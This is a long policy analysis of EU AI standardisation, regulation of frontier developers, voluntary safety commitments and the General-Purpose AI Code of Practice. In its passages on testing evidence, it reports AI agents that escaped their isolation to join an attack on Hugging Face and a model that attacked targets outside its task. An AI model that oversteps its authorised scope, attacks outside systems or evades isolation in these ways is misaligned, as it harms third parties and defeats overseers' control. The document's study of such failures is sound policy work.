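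By 2026 the deadline had passed, and the Commission could have argued that a cited standard was not coming soon enough. In February it said it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to support the committee, whose standards would reflect a consensus between industry and society, and suggested that guidance might fill the gaps. The hiring company could learn from guidance what officials thought, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

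The Commission has written such specifications before, in a 2022 regulation that sets out how well tests for infections such as HIV and hepatitis must perform. But medical testing has established methods and agreed measures of accuracy, and equivalent rules for software that ranks job applicants would be much harder to write. Officials might also have taken as long as the committee. Still, the Commission could have started with logging, where the technical questions are simpler, and had something ready if the committee failed again. A fallback has little effect on a late standard-setter if everyone knows the regulator does not want to use it.

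### The price of late standards

The duties for hiring software and other sensitive uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It did not change the timetable for duties on general-purpose models.

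According to its preamble, late standards had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and approve certifiers. Another reason was that the Commission had not issued the common specifications and alternative guidance it was responsible for. Business groups had also lobbied for a pause, as Mondaq reported while Parliament was still considering the Commission's proposal.

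The argument for waiting is respectable. If the duties had applied in August 2026, the hiring company would have had to guess what 27 national authorities meant by appropriate accuracy, and they might have given different answers. A large software company could have paid lawyers to prepare, but a start-up might have left the market or bought a binder of documents from a consultant, as small British firms did with risk assessments. A company might also have redesigned its product twice, first to fit its own reading of the Act and again when the standard appeared. Some products would have needed a certificate from an outside body that no authority had yet approved.

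But the essential requirements are supposed to work without standards. Article 40 makes the standards voluntary, and British employers have long had to meet a general duty even where no approved code exists. A company can keep logs, check its training data and give a human the power to override its software before a committee has agreed on the best method. Job applicants, borrowers and pupils also lose 16 months of protection under the Act, though they had no say in how quickly CEN and CENELEC worked.

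The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit lawfully sold before then exempts all others of the same type and model. If the company launches its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. The later start date therefore exempts more products and gives their makers a reason to avoid improvements big enough to end the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

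Tying legal duties to unfinished standards also gives some of the experts who write them an incentive to stall, because they work for companies that benefit from delay. The Commission had proposed starting the duties a set period after it confirmed that enough standards and other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and governments chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, which is prudent, although the original dates were also fixed and were still extended.

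The case for delay is strongest for products that needed a certifier when none yet existed. The hiring company can normally assess its own software, so legislators could have let its duties begin on time and suspended fines for honest mistakes on points that no standard covered. The company would then have had to start work, and regulators would have learned from its early attempts. Legislators should at least have limited the exemption for existing products, because the delay in standards did not justify excusing those products after the standards arrived.

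### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI committee, JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish who employs the experts, make consultants disclose their clients and release meeting minutes. The Commission has similar rules for its own expert groups.

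The Commission replied that writing technical specifications requires people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also cited a survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts.

Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The committee's membership list shows which national body nominated each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the campaigners that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what, or for whom. The survey's independent experts might include consultants whose clients include technology companies. Even an accurate count would not measure influence, since an engineer whose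 employer pays her to attend every meeting will usually have more of it than a volunteer who attends when he can.

A better defence of the standards bodies than the head count is that groups representing small firms, consumers and workers take part. CEN-CENELEC says that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants in European AI standardisation. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group for small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the standard. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation about €366,000, although these grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI. These groups can speak in the committee, but only the national standards bodies can vote.

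The measures of October 2025 made this balance more fragile. Choosing a small drafting team from people already active favours organisations that could afford to take part, and skipping the second vote removes a chance to object to late changes. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the groups and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

Critics also object that some of the decisions are not technical. An engineer can measure how much weight a lift cable holds before it breaks, and nearly everybody agrees that it should not break, but people disagree about what counts as bias in hiring software. Suppose the software recommends 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women. A standard could treat the gap as acceptable, require the company to explain it, or ignore it and compare how often the software rejects well-qualified men and women. Each choice reflects a view about fairness.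 In the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho described these as "broader discretionary choices" that go beyond technical questions.

The Commission responds that it checks every standard before citing it, and that Parliament and member states can object afterwards. These safeguards work best when a standard contradicts the law. The AI Act doesn't specify an acceptable gap between men and women, so if drafters quietly set one in a standard, it might not contradict the Act. The Commission also tells drafters in its checklist not to interpret the law, which is difficult when the law uses the word "appropriate" and they have to describe a test with a clear result.

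It would be better for the committee to decide how to measure a gap and what a company must record, and for legislators, regulators and courts to decide how large a gap is acceptable. American judges drew the same line between scientific findings and policy judgements in the dispute over ozone. The standard would be less convenient for companies, because they could follow it exactly and still not know whether their software was fair enough. But they would have comparable figures to show a regulator, and discrimination law would continue to apply in any case.

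Greater openness would also make it easier to see when the committee had crossed that line. In November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to act on the standards bodies' transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the minutes and the names of the experts' employers would not require a new AI law or delay any draft. Some companies might send fewer experts if the public could see what they argued for, but for standards on fundamental rights, the openness is probably worth that loss.

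## Why AI developers are a different case: the arguments since 2023

When the Commission asked for its AI standards in May 2023, researchers were already debating how to regulate frontier developers. European product law sorts AI systems by their use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to write a standard for, and its developer may not know what it can do until after training. Researchers proposed three ways of applying expert-written standards to such models, which differ mainly in who would write the details and when.

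### Expert standards with a regulator behind them

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies of models spread. For example, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites in breach of the terms. The paper's 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

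They wanted developers to try out safety measures with academics and civil society, and standards bodies to write up what worked, which governments could later make compulsory. The first standards would require developers to assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and match the conditions of release to the risk found. If a new danger emerged after release, the developer would have to repeat the assessment.

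A regulator would need reports, audits and protected whistleblowers to know what developers were doing. To enforce the standards, it could name offenders, fine them or keep them off the market. It could also require a licence before a developer releases a model widely, and perhaps before it trains one. Licensing would let the regulator block a release instead of fining the developer afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and they admitted that nobody yet had an adequate set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, a regulator would have little basis for refusing a licence.

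### Private regulators for hire

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, were concerned about who would write the tests. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. They had published an earlier version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their view, governments lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements for AI, while industry standards bodies have the skill but no democratic authority. The lack of authority didn't matter much in 1836, when a private institute in the United States wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers, since everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree more about what makes hiring software fair.

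They would therefore have the government set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private companies as regulators. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its methods achieve that outcome. Every carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would audit their results and could withdraw a licence.

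Hadfield and Clark also apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would decide which companies deserve a licence. At first it would apply the principle that the testing must justify "high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for non-state groups to produce listed biological agents. The group would decide what counts as high confidence, review the licensed companies often, and gradually add more specific requirements or numerical measures.

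The scheme is more convincing for cars than for weapons. A government can count crashes and trace them to the private regulator responsible, but it can't count the attacks that good testing prevented. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which takes expertise that the government was assumed to lack. There may also be too few customers. Hadfield and Clark accept that each market must be large enough to support several regulators, and suggest limiting the share that any one of them can serve. With only a handful of frontier developers, a private regulator that lost one client might lose a large part of its income, which could discourage it from writing an unfavorable report.

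### Principles first and rules later

Schuett and his co-authors also thought the tests were immature, and concluded that the law should not prescribe most of them yet. *From Principles to Rules* proposes that a statute first require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", or set a similarly broad requirement. Each developer would choose its own methods, but might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release.

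The second part of the plan is close supervision. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct bad practice, while outside evaluators tested the models and audited developers' compliance with their own policies. The chapter suggests stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. The government would also urgently recruit people who could judge a safety case without outside help. As good practice emerged and the regulator's staff improved, more of the requirements would become rules.

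In the invented case, the developer could begin with its virologists if its safety case persuaded the regulator. Once several developers had submitted results from different tests, the regulator could see which tests detected dangerous knowledge that the others missed, and require the best. A few requirements, such as the kinds of information that developers must report, could be rules from the first day. Others should stay open for longer. For example, a standard might specify how well a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards but let the developer choose the safeguards, because the best techniques keep changing.

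The plan depends on supervision. If a legislature adopted the principles but postponed hiring supervisors, developers would be left to judge their own safety cases, roughly as they were under the voluntary standards of the time.

### How developers treated voluntary standards

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight public commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments had no legal effect, and the White House set up no system for monitoring them.

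*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from their original wording. It scores 16 companies on these questions, using what each company had published by the end of 2024 as evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

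Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld details for fear of helping attackers, or because they could not disclose information they had shared with governments. Some signatories also did little model development, so a commitment to protect model weights was a poor fit for them.

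The study is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of safety. The result is still damaging for a voluntary standard, because only public pressure enforces it and the public can't apply pressure without information. The commitments also gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had, for instance, empowered its trust and safety teams, so the researchers had to invent their own. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role and a public report from each company on what it has done, perhaps after six months.

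A company can also change a promise it wrote itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version of the policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, as Anthropic explains in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

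The reasoning behind the change is that a careful company that stops while its rivals continue loses influence and money, and a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway. But a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A pause that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead requires it to give up much less and protects the public less. Anthropic's problem is a good argument for a standard that binds every developer, and by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. The change is also a warning to legislators who want to enforce companies' own safety frameworks, since such a law achieves little if a company can weaken its framework whenever competition gets harder.

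### The seven assumptions two years later

Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their preference for principles and said a regime with more rules might be better if any proved wrong. The evidence since then supports most of them, but some of it casts doubt on whether regulators can supervise developers well enough.

Their first assumption was that risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A rule written that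 spring would probably have required testing agents only one at a time.

They also assumed that many safety practices were still at an early stage. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK AI Security Institute, told a standards summit in March 2025 that the pace of development would make standards difficult to devise. Developers were already anticipating riskier systems than the ones on sale. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that safety practices were at an early stage, because the accident happened during a safety-relevant test, and anyone who had made that test compulsory would have had to rewrite it within weeks.

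The evidence is more mixed on whether developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They employ many of the leading researchers and have unrestricted access to their own models, and OpenAI developed the now common method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. But outsiders can do important work when a developer gives them access. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Much of the developers' advantage comes from access to their models, which a law can require them to share.

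That test is also relevant to the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and information. Britain has clearly acquired expertise. On information, Ilott said in 2025 that his institute had no power to compel developers to submit models, and that they cooperated because they wanted to know about any dangers. Hersey reports no complaint from him about this, but voluntary cooperation is a weak basis for supervision, because a developer might want to hear about a danger it can fix in a week and be much less keen on a finding that could delay a release for months.

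Schuett and his co-authors also assumed that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Europe's first AI standard partly supports this, since the Commission assessed it in far less time than the experts took to draft it. But judging whether a model is safe is much harder than checking a document about procedures. A regulator that reads a safety case has to trust the measurements in it, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks no longer measure the strongest models reliably. This assumption is the weakest of the seven, and the plan to begin with principles relies heavily on it, because a principle has little force if the regulator can't tell a good safety case from a bad one.

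Few people dispute that developers' interests differ from the public's, and Anthropic's change of policy is an example, but the difference can be exaggerated. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, OpenAI had just been through a very public accident, and a safety regime can't depend on every developer having had a recent accident to make it cautious.

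The last assumption, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, has held up best. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Unlike most small firms, such a company can afford specialists to work out what an "acceptable level" of risk means. It can also afford lawyers to argue that its existing practice is acceptable, so the regulator needs enough money to argue back.

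### When a rule is worth its cost

Even if regulators could write a good test, it might not last long enough to be worth writing. Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule usually takes more work to create than a principle, because somebody has to research and settle its content in advance. A principle takes more work to use, because everyone who applies it has to work out what it means, as does the court or regulator that later judges them. People are also more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

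Rules for AI can be very specific. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and to refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers must compile at least 500 questions of each kind. Anyone can count refusals, so the rule is easy to apply. Under a principle such as "the model must be safe", each developer would have to choose its own measure and defend it.

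Suppose frontier developers make forty release decisions a year, and a rule saves $100,000 on each, or $4 million a year, because nobody has to design a test or argue about whether it was adequate. Suppose also that each rewrite of the rule costs $5 million in research, consultation and retraining. If the regulator rewrites the rule every two years, the rewrites cost an average of $2.5 million a year, leaving a net saving of $1.5 million a year. If it has to rewrite the rule twice a year, the rewrites cost $10 million a year, and the net loss is $6 million a year.

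All these figures are invented, but they show what matters. A rule pays for itself when

*decisions per year × saving per decision × years between rewrites*

comes to more than the cost of a rewrite. In this example the rule has to last at least 15 months. The number of decisions makes an enormous difference. American federal courts sentence more than 66,000 people a year, so a $5 million rewrite every year would pay for itself if it saved about $76 a case. With forty releases, it would have to save $125,000 on each.

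The calculation leaves out the harm that a bad test can do. If an outdated rule raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by only 0.15 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the $1.5 million gain from the two-year rule. Principles can also lead to bad tests, because a careless developer who is free to choose its own test may choose a useless one. Kaplow's article also discusses how simple rules cover some conduct they shouldn't and miss some they should. A fixed set of questions about weapons would have both faults.

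If the regulator kept the changeable parts of a standard in a separate test protocol that cost $1 million to update, two updates a year would cost $2 million, and the rule's benefits would again exceed its costs. The regulator would still need a lawful way to make these updates quickly, and a procedure like Ofcom's would be too slow for most of them.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how long a test might remain useful. It measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in a two-year review interval. A horizon of one hour when the regulator wrote the test would grow to 64 hours by the first review, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

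Ofcom took about sixteen months to get from consultation to its first codes, enough time for four doublings, or a factor of 16. The yearly cycle of American sentencing amendments would allow a factor of eight, and the Clean Air Act's five-year interval would allow a factor of more than 32,000. The last figure shows how badly a fixed five-year interval would suit frontier AI, though it should not be taken as a forecast.

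Two sources from 2026 support a doubling time of about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic says "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*, though it has a commercial interest in showing rapid growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 but about seven months for the period since 2019. Over two years, the tasks models can complete would become about 11 times longer at seven months per doubling, and nearly 300 times longer at 89 days.

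The measurements have also become less certain as models have improved. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, or little more than a month's growth at the four-month rate. More seriously, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model reached that limit in spring 2026. So the recent trend may have sped up or slowed down without this measure showing it.

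A model also does not become 64 times more dangerous because it can finish tasks that are 64 times longer. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model's knowledge of virology could improve at a different rate. The calculation is better evidence that a fixed test will become obsolete than of how dangerous models will be by then.

A review clause for AI should therefore depend on events as well as dates. In the invented case, the regulator might have to review the two-group comparison as soon as people using a model scored so highly that the test could no longer be used to distinguish that model from a better one. Developers would have to report these scores promptly, since they would usually see them first.

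### Courts, firms and developers compared

Frontier developers differ from the judges and employers for whom legislators designed the older systems, and speed is only part of the difference.

| | Courts | Ordinary firms | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Hundreds of judges or more | Very many, most of them small | A handful |
| Who holds the information | Both sides present it in court | The firm, but inspectors can visit and know the industry | Mostly the developer |
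| Stake in the outcome | No financial stake | Precautions cost money | Delay costs revenue and may cost the lead |
| Who reviews departures | Appeal courts | Inspectors, then criminal courts | A regulator, if the law gives it the power |
| Comparable decisions | Over 66,000 federal sentencings a year in the US | Thousands of similar workplaces | Perhaps dozens of major releases a year |
| Reversibility of harm | An appeal can shorten a sentence but not give back time served | Injuries can be permanent but usually affect one site | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published or stolen weights |

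Supervision is easier in one respect because there are so few frontier developers. HSE could never put an inspector in every workplace, but a regulator could keep several people at each frontier developer, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. It could also negotiate the details with each company and notice quickly when one changed its practice. But supervisors who spend years in the same few offices may start to see things as the companies do.

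Because there are few developers, there are also few cases to compare, unlike in sentencing. A regulator that sees a few dozen major releases a year, each of a new model, will struggle to tell whether a developer's unusual test improved on the usual one or was an excuse to avoid it. The regulator therefore needs to collect more information from each case. Developers could report near misses and failed tests as well as accidents, and the regulator could ask two teams to test the same model by different methods.

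The bigger difference is what happens after a mistake. When an employer's alternative to an approved code proves inadequate, a court can convict the employer, and other employers can learn from the case before many more people get hurt, so it is reasonable to let employers act first and defend themselves later. A company that keeps its model on its own computers is in a somewhat similar position, because it can add safeguards or switch the model off.

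That option disappears once the weights are public. LLaMA spread within a week, and no penalty on Meta could have retrieved the copies. Keeping the weights secret is not a permanent solution either, because competitors often catch up. Anderljung and colleagues found that developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. An outside group matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in about two years and published its version for anyone to use.

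A standard for developers should therefore treat hosted models differently from models whose weights are published. For a hosted model, a developer could be free to replace the prescribed test with one run by its virologists, provided it tells the regulator and can withdraw the model quickly. The regulator should have to agree that the virologists' test is good enough before the developer publishes a model's weights.

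## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The European Union already regulates frontier developers through the AI Act, which lets them offer a model online or publish its weights without the regulator's prior approval. They must first assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can investigate afterwards whether they did so properly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties.

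### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that places one on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold belongs in this group. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

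Many summaries of the code confuse three legal effects: giving providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, creating a presumption of compliance, and guaranteeing compliance. The code has only the first. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Act attaches no presumption to the code, so if the Commission thinks that a company which followed it tested its model badly, the Commission has no presumption to rebut. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* correctly notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance.

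Under the EU's AI Act, only following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. Signing the code does not, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) tells companies that it should give them a "presumption of compliance". The Commission has not yet cited a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and the code is meant to fill the gap until it does.

The third effect is "general validity". Article 56, as adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union, by a decision that national governments vote on in committee. The Act does not define the phrase, which could mean that every provider may rely on the code or that every provider must measure itself against it. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board of national representatives took the lighter step of assessing the code as adequate. The Omnibus of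 July 2026 also changed the arrangements for codes. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a system in which the Commission assesses a code and writes common rules only if the code is inadequate. It describes this system when discussing the labelling of AI-generated content, so the change may not affect the code for models in the same way.

A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", much like a British employer who departs from an approved code. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code alone. But when it sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code, which gives companies another reason to sign.

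### How the experts wrote it

The Act gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text and revise it in response to comments. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the process had nearly 1,000 participants.

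The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The chairs still worked much faster than the committee writing Europe's AI product standards, probably because a few chairs could settle disagreements without needing a consensus of national bodies.

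The biggest change between drafts made the code less specific. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attached performance indicators to its measures, some of them numerical. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they removed all the indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect the indicators back. Reports take longer to check than numerical targets because someone has to read and judge them, so the change moved work from the code's drafters to its future enforcers.

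The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The chairs merged several commitments and weakened some in the process. For example, a separate promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns became one of several signs of a healthy "risk culture". The chairs also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every developer of such models had to assess to a list of risks for developers to consider.

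Meta and Google complained publicly in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the chairs were making it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained about the AI standards committee, objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less access. The chairs say only that they made "difficult trade-offs" after feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, so it is hard to trace any one change to any one lobby. Developers got a shorter code with fewer numbers, but it still included outside testing, which Google had opposed.

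### The safety chapter, step by step

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the third covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third chapter with a statement by its chairs.

A developer first writes a framework explaining how it will manage risk, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework sets trigger points, such as a given amount of training compute, at which the developer will run quick tests on a model still in development. The framework must also estimate when the developer's models will become more dangerous than any it has built so far.

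The developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and describe how each risk could lead to harm.

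The chapter next requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". It gives both kinds of test from the invented case as examples but prescribes neither, so the developer could use its virologists. The developer could not rely on the two-group comparison alone, because evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Independent external evaluators must normally also take part, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

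After testing, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users find a way around the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

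Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. They might include removing dangerous material from the training data or limiting early access to vetted users. The developer must also protect the weights from theft, at a minimum by a group equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months, good equipment and a budget of up to €1 million. This security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then obtain them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

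The AI Office should have a report by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report contains the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete results.

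The developer must keep monitoring the model after release. It must give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The deadline for a first report after an accident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices at once, which is one reason the monitoring duty matters.

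### Who decides what is safe enough

The chapter uses rules mainly for procedure and leaves the hardest judgements to principles.

| Step | What the developer decides | What the chapter fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Which additional risks are systemic | Four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Evaluating | Which tests suit the model | Open-ended testing and five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
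| Accepting risk | Where each tier begins and how wide the safety margin is | At least one measurable tier that the model has not reached |
| Securing the weights | Which protections to use, if they achieve the listed aims | A minimum strength of attacker |
| Reporting | How much detail the risk justifies | An update at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Handling incidents | How to correct the fault | First reports within two to 15 days |

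This is close to the mix that Schuett and his co-authors recommended. The drawback is that two companies can follow the chapter faithfully and still disagree about how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

The phrase "state of the art" is supposed to stop developers from settling such questions in whatever way suits them. The chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A signatory might therefore have to adopt a better test that an academic group had only just published, even if the industry had not yet accepted it. But for many tests there is no agreement on where the forefront is, and the people best able to judge often work for the developers.

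In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers choose what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she objects that they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

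Her complaint is too strong for companies that signed the safety chapter, because they must justify to the AI Office why they accepted each risk, keep a record of key decisions and explain on request why they chose one method over another. She is right that these explanations are hard to compare, since each company uses its own risk tiers. Outsiders also see little of them, because signatories have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A common set of questions would help the AI Office notice when one developer accepted a result that another had treated as a reason to stop.

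### Revising the code and reinterpreting it

Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", with no set date. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code came with a firmer promise that the AI Office would review it at least every two years, which would mean by the summer of 2027.

The chairs wanted more than this, and in the statement published by the Future of Life Institute they asked the Commission to present the code together with a mechanism for updating it. This would include regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting. In very rare cases, the Commission could also make emergency updates that took effect immediately. No formal revision appears to have begun by December 2026, even though that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic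 would have been a good reason to start one early.

The AI Office has instead developed the code by interpreting it. It meets the code's signatories in a Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered how to apply the safety and copyright chapters. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the report that the AI Office published on 3 August. Its most important point concerned "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer count only the danger its model adds to that of models already available. The AI Office said that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures.

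A marginal-risk clause can undo the rest of a framework. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds almost no risk, and a third can then make the same argument by pointing to the second. In February, Anthropic relied on similar reasoning about competitors when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The AI Office needed one meeting and a short report to establish its position, which makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use in Europe.

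A longer piece of guidance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), followed in October. It interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it follows a set list of arrangements, such as having at least one executive who monitors risk without also running research or products. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other dangerous industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

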